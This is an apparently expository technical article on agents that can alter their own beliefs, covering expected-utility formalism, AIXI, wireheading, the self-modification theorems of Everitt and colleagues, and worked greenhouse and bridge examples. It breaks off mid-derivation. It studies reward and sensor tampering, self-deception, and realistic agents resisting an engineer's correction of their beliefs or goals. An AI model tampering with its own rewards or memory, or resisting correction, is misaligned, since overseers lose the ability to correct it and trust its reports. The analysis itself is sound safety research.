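# Delusion and self-deception in agents that can alter their own beliefs about the world

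## Beliefs, utility and choice in a formal agent

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal. The usual method is to maximize expected utility. For each action, the agent lists the ways the future might go, multiplies how good each one is by how probable it is, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. This method takes the probabilities as given, but a physical machine has to store them in memory or in code, and a capable enough machine may find a way to change them. It could then raise the total without improving anything, by coming to believe that better outcomes are more likely.

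A robot looks after a greenhouse through the winter. Each night it either lights the heater, which burns fuel, or leaves it off, in which case a frost will kill the plants. The robot can also change the memory cell that stores its probability of frost. If it writes in a very small number, it will expect the plants to survive without the heater and will save the fuel, but the actual risk of frost will be the same. Whether an expected-utility agent would ever have a reason to write that number depends on how it calculates the value of an action and which probabilities it uses in the calculation.

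False beliefs can do harm even when no one chooses them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and is harmed as a result. The greenhouse robot is a stranger case because it would cause its own false belief.

### Actions, percepts and beliefs

At each time step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept. The percept is everything the agent receives at that step, which includes an observation and, in many models, a number called the reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a for an action, e for a percept, and h for the history, which is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. For the robot, an action is "heat" or "don't heat", a percept is the morning's thermometer reading with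 a count of living plants, and the history is its complete log of both.

In this account, an agent is a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Much of machine learning assumes the Markov property, meaning that a compact present state holds everything relevant to the future. The history-based setting does not, and people still build on it. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for agents that change themselves, defines both agent and environment as functions of the history, without assuming the Markov property.

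The agent has access only to the history and its belief, written ρ, not to the environment itself. It assigns probability ρ(e | h, a) to receiving percept e next if the history so far is h and it now takes action a.

The single function ρ covers every possible history in advance. When the robot has seen three frosts and starts to expect a fourth, ρ has not changed. The robot has only moved on to a longer history, for which ρ gave a higher probability of frost all along. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that a standard learning algorithm behaves differently as it learns but still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions, so it does not modify itself in their sense. To alter its beliefs, rather than just learn, the agent has to replace ρ with a different function or tamper with the stored history that goes into it.

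### Utility and the value of an action

A utility function u gives each history a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how good things are at that step. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, u returns the latest reward. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes such an agent as maximising the height of some bars on a screen by any available means. If a man raises the bars by pushing a button, the agent can help him achieve his goals, but it can also threaten him, deceive him or get someone else to push it. A utility function over the whole history can in principle refer to more than the bars, but its designer then has to specify in advance which patterns in the world are worth pursuing, which Heinisch concedes is strictly harder.

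Most agents face more than one step, and over an endless future a plain sum of utilities may be infinite. The standard remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies utility n steps away by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 twenty steps away counts for about 0.12, and a perfect future, with utility 1 at every step, totals 1/(1 − γ) = 10. No belief, however optimistic, can therefore raise the agent's expected utility above 10. The theory doesn't determine the right γ. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that the trade-off between near and distant reward in an endless task has no unique best solution, so somebody has to choose a scheme.

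The value of an action puts these pieces together:

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, a) · [ u(hae) + γ · V(hae) ]

V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a)

Here hae is the old history extended by the action and the percept. For each possible next percept, the agent adds the utility at that step to the discounted value of continuing from there, multiplies the total by the percept's probability, and sums the results over all percepts. V is the value of a history if the agent acts as well as it can from that point, so each equation uses the other, one step further into the future each time. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau use the same scheme but replace γ with a more general weighting of future steps.

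For the robot, take a single night and ignore the future term. Let utility be 1 if the plants live and the tank stays full, 0.9 if they live and the fuel is gone, and 0 if they die. Let the probability of frost be 0.4. Leaving the heater off is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Lighting it is worth 0.9 whatever the weather, so the robot lights it. If the 0.4 is overwritten with 0.01, leaving the heater off appears to be worth 0.99, which is more than 0.9, so the robot saves its fuel. But if frost still comes on four nights in ten, leaving the heater off is actually worth 0.6.

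The future term can decide between actions that tie on a single step. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always earns a reward of 1, while action 2 has an even chance of earning 2 or ending the interaction with no reward. Both actions have an expected reward of 1 on a single step, but an agent that keeps taking action 2 halves its chance of continuing each time. If the reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔. After action 2, the probabilities of the next percept add up to only one half. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure, and some authors interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. An agent convinced that action 2 never ends the interaction would calculate the value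 of always taking it as 2, and would choose it.

### Learning, and the permanence of zero

A Bayesian agent builds ρ from weighted hypotheses about its environment. The agent's probability for a percept is the weighted average of the percept's probabilities under each hypothesis. When a percept arrives, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the percept under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

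Suppose the robot has two hypotheses, a cold winter with frost on 70 per cent of nights and a mild one with frost on 20 per cent. If it gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, its probability of frost is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.4, the figure used above. After one frosty night, the weight of the cold winter rises to 0.28/0.4 = 0.7, and the probability of frost on the next night is 0.55.

Suppose something sets the weight of the cold winter to exactly zero. Zero times any number is zero, so the weight stays there, and after a hundred frosts in a row the robot still gives the next one a probability of 0.2. If the weight starts at one in a million instead, the cold winter becomes the more likely hypothesis after twelve frosts in a row, because each frost multiplies the odds in its favour by 3.5.

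The same goes for outcomes. If every hypothesis that has any weight rules out frost, no evidence can make the agent give frost a positive probability, because updating only moves weight between those hypotheses. If frost occurs anyway, applying the rule means dividing by zero, which gives no answer. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of pure logic. Everitt and colleagues follow this advice by defining ρ so that it gives every percept a positive probability.

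Giving a hypothesis zero weight is not always a fault. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring use deterministic hypotheses, each of which predicts one exact sequence of observations for a given sequence of actions. The agent learns only by ruling out hypotheses that its history has contradicted. These zero weights are harmless if the record of the evidence is sound, because they follow from that evidence. An agent that can edit its own weights, however, can give any hypothesis zero weight, whether or not the evidence contradicts it.

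### AIXI

Much of the theory concerns one idealised agent, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses the value equations above, with reward as utility. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. A program n bits long gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler environments get more weight and no computable environment starts at zero. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment, but no agent does better on average under this weighting.

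Nobody can build AIXI, because running through every program is not a computable task, and practical approximations have remained weak. Theorists use it to rule out lack of intelligence as an explanation for failure. Ring and Orseau remark that only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee is useful for studying the limits of computable agents. If even AIXI deceives itself, the fault probably lies in its goal or its situation, and more intelligence would not fix it. However, results about AIXI do not apply directly to trained systems. Genewein and colleagues compare the gap to the one between thermodynamics and a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

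### Agents outside and inside their world

The value equations assume that actions affect only future percepts and so cannot change the agent itself. The greenhouse robot breaks this assumption. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. The usual comparison is with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but has no body in the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei can treat himself as an unchanging atom, but Emmy is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and her parts can change.

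AIXI cannot consider being in Emmy's position, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. But any machine that people could build is in that position. *The Problem with AIXI* points out that any computable approximation of AIXI would be a physical object, open to unseen and sometimes drastic influence from its surroundings. Heinisch adds that the stored utility function is also a piece of memory, which an accident, a programmer or the agent itself may rewrite.

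An agent whose memory is physically stored acts on a record of its history, and that record may be false. Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell. It sometimes can, because an action that its own policy would not have chosen shows that the record has been forged. But they also construct an environment that defeats this test. The environment lets the record grow for a number of steps, cuts off half of the new entries, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. Every action left in the record is one the agent would have taken, so the record always looks genuine, while the forgeries accumulate for as long as the interaction lasts. In a companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that does not recognise that its memory or computing device might be altered may tend toward very risky behaviour.

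In those constructions the environment does the tampering. Agents built on language models, by contrast, routinely write to their own memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a write step that summarises, resolves contradictions and deletes, and warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. The experiments in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) provide evidence that the environment can also serve a reinforcement-learning agent as external memory. None of this is self-deception, but it makes the robot's writable memory cell seem fairly ordinary.

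An agent may also be able to change its own code. Everitt and colleagues model this by splitting each action into two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other sets the policy or, in a second version, the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent cannot change ρ in either version. They regard policy and utility as the most important targets, since these cover how the agent will behave and how it will evaluate what happens. That is a reasonable place to start, but evaluation depends on probabilities as well as utilities, as the robot with its 0.01 shows. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) has a broader model, in which a self-modifying agent may also alter its family of hypotheses, its rule for updating them, and the layer that decides which edits to accept.

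### Delusion, self-deception and wireheading

Delusion is any mismatch between the world and the percepts or beliefs an agent acts on, whatever the cause. Self-deception occurs when an agent replaces a belief with one that its evidence does not support, in order to gain something from holding the new belief. Wireheading is raising the measure of success without achieving what it was meant to measure.

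A robot with a broken thermometer suffers from a delusion. A robot that overwrites its probability of frost with 0.01 deceives itself. A robot that earns reward for high temperature readings and holds its thermometer over a candle is wireheading, though it may know that the plants are freezing. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them, is a general model of this kind of sensor tampering.

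Definitions of "wireheading" vary. Everitt and Hutter (2016) use the term for reinforcement learners that shortcut the reward sensor. Everitt and colleagues reserve it for tampering with evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and they do not count such tampering as self-modification. The wider definition also covers self-deception when the measure that increases is the agent's own expected utility.

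## An agent that can set its own probabilities

Everitt and colleagues used two-part actions to represent changes of policy and utility function, and the same kind of action can change a belief. A belief-setting action is a pair (w, ρ′), where w is what the agent does in the world and ρ′ is the belief it will use from the next step on. If ρ is the current belief, the pair (w, ρ) leaves it unchanged. For the greenhouse robot, "leave the heater off and store 0.01 as the probability of frost" and "light the heater and keep 0.4" are two belief-setting actions.

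The new belief can be any assignment of probabilities to percepts, given the world actions and percepts so far, but it cannot depend on the agent's earlier beliefs. This restriction avoids a circularity that Everitt and colleagues encountered with agents that can change their own policies. A policy assigns actions to histories, so if every policy could appear inside an action, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. They let the agent install only policies that have names, such as computer programs, and accept that some policies have none.

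Ordinary learning can't replace a belief-setting action. A frosty night would raise the robot's probability of frost from 0.4 to 0.55, but a mild night would lower it to 0.30. The average forecast for the following night is then 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.4, the same as before. This holds for any observation the robot might arrange to make. An agent that follows the updating rule can hope for good news but can't expect it on average, so it has to break the rule to become more optimistic on purpose.

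### Judging by the new belief

One way to rate a belief-setting action is to compute expected utility with the belief it installs:

Q(h, (w, ρ′)) = Σₑ ρ′(e | h, w) · [ u(hwe) + γ · V′(hwe) ]

V′ is the usual value of a history, with ρ′ in place of ρ throughout. The sum is the believed value of the action. It is a weighted average of the terms in brackets, one for each percept, with weights that add up to 1. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and equals it only when all the weight is on that term. If the agent is free to choose the weights, it maximizes the believed value by putting probability 1 on the best percept after every history. "Best" includes future rewards, so a percept with no immediate reward can still be best if good enough things may follow it.

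If p is the robot's probability of frost, leaving the heater off is worth 1 − p, and lighting it is worth 0.9 whatever p is. A robot that judges its options by the new belief therefore sets p to 0 and leaves the heater off, since that is then worth 1.

The agent can gain only so much this way, because it keeps its utility function and stored history and can only believe in futures consistent with that history. If the robot's utility is 0 on every night after its log records that the plants died, then once the log records this, no forecast can raise the believed value above 0 unless the robot also edits the log.

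If every percept must keep some positive probability, as in Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can't give the best percept a probability of 1. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the average, as does any further increase. The agent can therefore get arbitrarily close to the maximum average but never reach it, so no belief is optimal.

### The theorems on policies and utility functions

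Everitt and colleagues examined when a 2008 argument by Steve Omohundro holds. Omohundro argued that an intelligent system will protect its goals because they are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them. Their running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won, and its utility is the latest reward. A bug lets the agent submit, in place of a move, a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

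Whether the agent submits the command depends on which of three value functions it maximises. Write u and π for the utility function and policy now in force, and u′ and π′ for the ones that the action installs:

Hedonistic: Q = Σₑ ρ(e | h, w) · [ u′(hwe) + γ · V(hwe, π) ]

Ignorant: Q = Σₑ ρ(e | h, w) · [ u(hwe) + γ · V(hwe, π) ]

Realistic: Q = Σₑ ρ(e | h, w) · [ u(hwe) + γ · V(hwe, π′) ]

The last term is the value of continuing from there under the policy in brackets. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility functions. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it installs, while the realistic agent knows that the installed policy will choose them.

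By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent does best by installing the utility function that always returns 1. Every step then scores 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can score more. This total doesn't depend on the world action, so the chess agent can make any move, sensible or not. Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its changed self will behave, since the agent still judges outcomes by the changed self's utility function.

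Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent. If two policies are identical except that they install different successors at one step, their ignorant values are equal, because the calculation leaves out the installed policy. The agent therefore has no reason to either seek or avoid self-modification. Everitt and colleagues count anything that ends up changing the policy as self-modification, including a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer. An ignorant rover avoids the rock if hitting it reduces utility in some other way, but it doesn't account for the damage to its own judgement.

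Theorem 16 gives the reassuring result. If the agent's initial policy maximises the realistic value, then at every later step, whatever percepts have arrived, the current policy picks an action as good as the initial policy's choice, judged by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy has acted optimally so far and is about to install a successor that would act badly after some percept. Because ρ gives every percept a positive probability, that bad response makes installing the successor less valuable than keeping the original. Installing it would therefore not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption. If ρ gave the percept a probability of zero, the bad response would not lower the successor's calculated value, and the agent might install it.

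Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, which makes it more useful for safety. It also means that a designer needn't penalise self-modification in the utility function. Such a penalty might rule out harmless changes, such as a faster version of the same program. A successor may still respond badly to histories that the agent's own behaviour will never produce.

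Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they use the realistic value to measure performance. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows in advance what each modification will do and that it optimises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails for agents whose choices are slightly suboptimal. Even an agent that meets both assumptions may tamper with the chess program to make it send high rewards, because the theorem's guarantee covers only the utility function and not the percepts that go into it.

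### Extending the result to beliefs

None of these theorems covers a change of belief, because the agent cannot alter ρ. Assumption 8 adds that ρ's predictions do not depend on modifications the agent has made. Covering changes of belief requires extending the model and making a separate argument.

The three value functions extend easily to this case. A hedonistic agent judges by the new belief, ρ′, as the robot did when it stored a zero. An ignorant agent weighs percepts by its current belief, ρ, and assumes that it will keep choosing what is best under ρ. A realistic agent also weighs percepts by ρ, but it predicts that after the change it will choose whatever looks best under ρ′.

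For the ignorant agent the counterpart of Theorem 15 is immediate, since ρ′ appears nowhere in its calculation. The realistic agent takes a few lines more. Let π be a policy that has the highest possible value under ρ from every history, and let π′ be the policy that the agent would follow after switching to ρ′. For any world action w:

Q(h, (w, ρ′)) = Σₑ ρ(e | h, w) · [ u(hwe) + γ · V(hwe, π′) ]

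≤ Σₑ ρ(e | h, w) · [ u(hwe) + γ · V(hwe, π) ] = Q(h, (w, ρ))

Both lines compute V using ρ and differ only in the policy the agent follows after the percept. By definition, no policy has a higher value than π under ρ. This includes π′, so no term in the upper sum exceeds the corresponding term in the lower one. This still holds if the agent changes its beliefs again later, because however it modifies itself, its world actions amount to some ordinary policy. Everitt and colleagues use the same fact in their proofs.

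So, judged by its current belief, an agent never gains by changing that belief, and it avoids a loss only if the changed agent would act just as well. A realistic agent therefore protects its decisions rather than its beliefs as such. The greenhouse robot, considering only the coming night, lights the heater whenever the probability of frost is above 0.1. It is indifferent between keeping its probability at 0.4 and changing it to 0.5 or 0.11, because it would light the heater in each case. It objects to changing it to 0.09, because it would then leave the heater off.

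The proof also assumes that the world responds to w in the same way whatever belief is in the agent's memory. Everitt and colleagues defend the corresponding assumption in their model as reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The assumption is less secure for beliefs, because other people may respond to an agent's confidence, and hopeful beliefs can then lead to better results for the agent.

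### The bridge

An agent must cross a river once a day. A detour is safe and always gives a reward of 0.8. A bridge gives a reward of 1 if it holds, but on each crossing it collapses with probability 0.1, which kills the agent and makes the reward 0 for that day and all later days. The discount factor is 0.9.

The bridge has a higher expected reward than the detour on any single day, 0.9 against 0.8, but it is much worse over the long run. Always taking the detour is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The value V of always crossing satisfies V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × V), so V = 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. Even crossing once and taking the detour ever after is worth only 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 8) = 7.38, so an agent with accurate beliefs always takes the detour.

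The agent now gets one chance, on the first day, to set its probability of a collapse to zero. If it does, it will cross every day from then on, or from the second day if it takes the detour on the first. An agent certain that the bridge is safe believes that crossing every day is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The three kinds of agent rate the four options as follows.

| Option on the first day | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
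|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, keep the belief | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Detour, believe the bridge is safe | 9.8 | 8 | 5.06 |
| Cross, keep the belief | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| Cross, believe the bridge is safe | 10 | 7.38 | 4.74 |

The agent's original belief is accurate, so the realistic column also gives the actual values. The hedonistic agent picks the option it values at 10 and gets 4.74. The ignorant agent takes the detour today and has no preference about what to believe, since it expects to keep taking the detour either way. If it breaks the tie by choosing certainty, it will take the bridge tomorrow, and its actual value drops from 8 to 5.06. The realistic agent foresees this, so it takes the detour and keeps its belief.

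It makes little difference when the new belief takes effect. If the old belief still applies to the first day's percept, the hedonistic agent rates crossing with the new belief at 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 9 and taking the detour with it at 9.8. The agent therefore spends one more day on the safe road before it starts to cross, and 9.8 is still higher than 8.

Forbidding the agent from being certain does not solve the problem either. An agent that believes the probability of collapse is ε values constant crossing at (1 − ε)/(1 − 0.9 × (1 − ε)). This is 9.08 for ε = 0.01, 9.90 for ε = 0.001, and 9.9999 for one in a million. Crossing looks better than the detour once ε falls below 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent, so a fairly modest distortion is enough to make the agent cross the bridge. Rounding can also defeat the ban. Standard double-precision arithmetic computes 1 minus 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1, so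 an agent that never stores a probability of zero can still value crossing at 10.

In the example, the hedonistic agent ends up on the bridge because it can change only one number. If it could also change its belief about the detour's payoff, it could believe that the payoff is 1. That belief also has a believed value of 10, and an agent that settled on it might keep to the safe road, with an actual value of 8. Because the agent judges each delusion by the new belief, it has no reason to prefer either. Theorem 14 likewise does not determine the world action. The harm from the self-deception depends on which of the equally pleasant beliefs the agent adopts and on what it then does.

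Judging by the current belief also causes a problem when that belief is wrong. Suppose the agent thinks the bridge collapses once in a hundred crossings, when the true figure is one in ten. It values constant crossing at 9.08. If an engineer offers to overwrite its 0.01 with the correct 0.1, the agent predicts that it would switch to the detour and get 8, so it declines. The proof applies to false beliefs as well as true ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding problem for utility functions, where a realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a mistake. The engineer can avoid this resistance by *telling* the agent about the bridge, because that supplies a percept and ρ already contains a response to percepts. If ρ treats engineers as reliable, the agent will change its forecast without objecting.

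### Utility and perceived utility

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the hedonistic agent's error more simply, as a programming mistake. A designer writes a function, CalculateUtility, that works out how good the world is from what the agent currently knows. The designer then programs the agent to take the action after which it expects this function to return the highest number.

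Such an agent may have to choose between making itself falsely believe that the world is in a very good state, through an action that really leads to a poor one, and bringing about a state that really is fairly good. If the false state would score highest, the agent chooses to be deceived. In the bridge example, the state it would believe in scores 10, the state it would really get scores 4.74, and the honest alternative scores 8.

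The agent correctly predicts that the belief will be false, and it knows what CalculateUtility will return once the belief is in place. JGWeissman's fix is to change what the agent maximises. It should predict the real results of each action and run CalculateUtility on them now, with its present knowledge. The deceptive option then scores 4.74, too low for the agent to choose it.

A maximiser of perceived utility isn't quite the same as an agent that judges by the new belief, as the bridge example shows. An agent that judges by the new belief ignores the true risk of collapse. A maximiser of perceived utility forecasts its own future reading with its current belief, so it accounts for the chance that it won't be alive to take the reading. If it takes the reading just after the change, it expects 10. After one crossing it expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, and after two it expects 8.1, still more than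 the 8 it would read if it kept to the detour. After three crossings it expects 7.29. An agent that cared only about a reading three crossings away would therefore reject the false belief, but only because its expected reading would be lower than 8.

### Would anyone build such an agent?

A natural objection is that no competent designer would build an agent that judges a change in its beliefs by the new belief. The standard value equation uses ρ, the belief the agent already has, and there is no obvious reason to replace it with ρ′, the new one. JGWeissman's repair takes a single change to the program. On this view, the hedonistic agent illustrates a problem with an equation that nobody uses.

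The objection is a good one for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. Such an agent uses its present model to predict the outcome of each action, scores the outcomes, and picks the action with the best score. If one possible action is to deceive itself, the agent predicts the consequences of being deceived in the same way.

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) distinguish between an agent that predicts future histories and scores them with its current reward function, which they call evaluating simulations, and an agent that predicts the rewards it will receive and adds them up, which they call simulating evaluations. Standard reinforcement learning simulates evaluations, so the agent has an incentive to do anything that raises its future evaluations, including changing whatever produces them. Evaluating simulations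 instead probably requires an explicit model. A model-free agent learns only how much reward to expect from each action, so there seems to be no way to separate its predictions from its scores, though Everitt and Hutter leave open whether one can be found.

Designers have also unintentionally built something close to ignorant agents. Everitt and Hutter observe that off-policy algorithms, which learn what an action would be worth if the agent chose perfectly from then on, usually fail to account for changes to the agent's own future choices. On-policy algorithms learn the value of what the agent actually does, and in at least some settings they appear to account for such changes. Designers usually choose between the two types for speed and stability, so how the agent treats its own corruption is a side effect of that choice.

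Something like judging by the new belief can also arise through a learner's memory. After each step, many reinforcement learners move their estimate for the action they took towards the reward they received plus γ times their estimate for the situation they are now in, which they read from memory. Suppose the bridge agent learns by this rule, and one of its actions is to take the detour and overwrite tomorrow's estimate with 10. It moves its estimate for that action towards 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 for the detour without overwriting. The learning rule doesn't include ρ′, and the learner has no separate ρ to edit, because its estimates combine how good the outcomes are with how probable they are. It still credits the overwriting with a gain that exists only in its memory. The effect may not last, since later rewards will pull the inflated estimate down unless the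 agent overwrites it again. A learner that never tries the overwriting action will also never learn to credit it.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, describe a version with explicit beliefs. A cleaning robot that loses reward for seeing dirt can do well by closing its eyes. One proposed fix is to reward the robot according to what it believes about the room, since closing its eyes doesn't make it believe that the room is clean. But the belief is stored in memory, and a robot that can inspect and edit its memory while running may write in whichever belief earns the most reward. It could also replace the subroutine that updates its beliefs with one that returns that belief whatever the robot observes. Majha and colleagues are unsure whether correct Bayesian updating would prevent this. Their worry seems right, because a rule for updating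 beliefs doesn't stop a program from overwriting the result.

Their model differs slightly from the belief-setting action because its reward depends on what the robot believes about the present state of the room, whereas ρ gives probabilities for future percepts. The evidence is also weaker than the argument, because none of the simulations by Majha and colleagues let an agent edit its beliefs. The simulated agents instead tampered with rewards and observations, and did so consistently when they could plan far enough ahead.

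A designer might try to protect the agent's memory by having the agent encrypt its history so that nothing can forge it. Orseau and Ring consider this approach and doubt that it works in general, because the agent can encrypt its history only if the environment lets it alter its own memory. Encryption looks even weaker when the agent itself has a motive to tamper, since it would presumably hold the key.

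The more direct remedy is to make a learner judge changes to itself by its current values, which requires adding a mechanism to ordinary learners. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski add one to a standard off-policy learner in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method treats every new piece of experience as a possible modification of the agent and forecasts how training would go with and without it.

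## When hopeful beliefs pay

The proof that an agent never gains by changing its belief assumes that beliefs matter only through the actions they lead to. Human beliefs also matter because people enjoy looking forward to things and because others treat them differently when they seem confident. The same would be true of an artificial agent if its designer rewarded it for expecting good outcomes, or if others could read its memory and respond to what it believed.

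### Enjoying the future in advance

Economists call the pleasure or dread of expecting something anticipatory utility. Tomasik (2014) describes an agent that gets part of its reward from its beliefs about its future rewards. Such an animal feels relief when it starts to believe it is safe from predators, even without any new sensory evidence, so it could in principle reward itself just by changing its beliefs. Tomasik thinks this is hard for people because no nerves run from the brain's control centres to the connections that store beliefs, so someone fleeing a predator can't just decide to believe they are on a beach. A program that can write to its own memory can change its stored beliefs directly.

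Two economists, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, worked out which beliefs would be best for a person who values anticipation. At each moment the person's happiness is the expected utility of their whole life, computed with whatever beliefs they hold. It includes the memory of past pleasures, the present one, and the anticipation of those to come. Well-being is the average of this happiness over all T periods of life:

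W = E[ (1/T) · Σₜ Êₜ(U) ]

The inner expectation, Êₜ, uses the person's beliefs, and the outer one, E, uses the true probabilities. The best beliefs maximize W, given that the person will act on them. Optimism raises the inner expectation directly, but it also leads to worse decisions. W includes the harm from those decisions, because good and bad events happen at their true rates whatever the person believes. The hedonistic agent of the previous section leaves that harm out.

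In this model, optimism raises W only because it feels good. If W counted only the pleasures themselves, without anticipation or memory, true beliefs would be best. A person with true beliefs already chooses the actions that maximise W, so any change in behaviour caused by a false belief would lower W.

An example shows how the gain and the loss compare. An investor with wealth of 1 can stake any share of it on an asset that returns double the stake with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Utility is the natural logarithm of final wealth. An investor who believes the probability of success is q does best to stake 2q − 1, which is 20 per cent of wealth if q is the true 0.6. The investor looks forward to the result in the first period and receives it in the second, so W is the average of anticipated and actual expected utility.

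| Belief in success | Share staked | Anticipated utility | Actual utility | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.61 | 22% | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 0.082 | −0.002 | 0.040 |
| 0.82 | 64% | 0.222 | −0.112 | 0.055 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.368 | −0.291 | 0.038 |

Raising the belief from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.0043 to anticipated utility and takes only about 0.0002 from actual utility. For small distortions, the gain is first-order and grows in proportion to the distortion, while the loss is second-order and grows with its square. The loss is so small because actual utility peaks at a stake of 20 per cent, where the curve is flat, so a slightly wrong stake does almost no harm. Some small amount of optimism is therefore always worth the loss in a problem like this one.

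The best amount of delusion can still be large. In the example, W peaks at a belief of about 0.82. The investor then stakes 64 per cent of their wealth and faces a gamble as bad as a certain loss of 11 per cent, while an investor with true beliefs faces one as good as a certain gain of 2 per cent. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that if an asset returns more on average than the safe one, the optimally deluded investor either buys more of it than an accurate investor would or bets against it. Such an investor may also buy an asset that loses money on average if, like a lottery ticket, it offers a small chance of a huge prize, because that chance gives them a lot to look forward to.

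Brunnermeier and Parker give three reasons why people with accurate beliefs might not drive such investors out of the market. They argue that optimal beliefs become more accurate when mistakes do more harm, which makes these investors harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias. They add that many economic environments favour risk-takers and that happiness is good for health. Only the health argument is clearly irrelevant to a machine. But if the investor in the example kept making the same bet with the same belief, they would typically lose about 11 per cent of their wealth each round, so they would be unlikely to survive in the market.

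The bridge is a harder case for optimism, because the agent can't make a slightly worse choice there. As long as its probability of a safe crossing is below about 0.976, it takes the detour and expects a value of 8, so a little optimism changes nothing. Just above that point it crosses, and its actual value drops to 4.74 while its believed value is still close to 8. If the agent deceives itself at all, it does best to become certain that the crossing is safe, which raises its believed value to 10. Suppose it adds k times its believed value on the first day to its actual value. Keeping the true belief is then worth 8 + 8k, and crossing with the false one is worth 4.74 + 10k, which is more if k is above about 1.63. An agent with k = 2 would therefore choose the bridge while fully aware of the risk.

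This agent uses its current belief to predict what the change will cause, so it avoids the kind of mistake that JGWeissman described. It rejects the delusion if it values anticipation too little. Its incentive to delude itself comes from what it values, so a designer can't remove that incentive by correcting how it judges changes.

### Putting a price on distortion

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a subconscious process sets the agent's beliefs once, before any decisions. This process has to use the true probabilities, which the agent must not know when acting. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, call this a model of a divided self. They point out that it is hard to extend to someone who chooses beliefs repeatedly, since that person would have to keep switching between two sets of probabilities.

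In their own model the agent judges its prospects by the new belief, as the hedonistic agent does, but it pays a price for moving away from the true probabilities. Write p(s) for the true probability of outcome s, q(s) for the chosen one and u(s) for the utility. For a given action, the agent chooses q to maximise

Σₛ q(s) · u(s) − θ · Σₛ q(s) · ln( q(s)/p(s) )

The second sum is the relative entropy of q with respect to p. It measures how strongly the evidence would be expected to favour q over p if q were true, so it is small when the two beliefs are hard to tell apart. The idea is that people can talk themselves into a belief more easily if experience doesn't plainly contradict it. The number θ is the price per unit of distortion. (Caplin and Leahy write the price as 1/θ, so a large θ in their paper means that distortion is cheap.)

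The chosen probabilities have to sum to one. With a multiplier λ for that constraint, the best q satisfies, for every outcome,

u(s) − θ · [ ln( q(s)/p(s) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for q(s) gives

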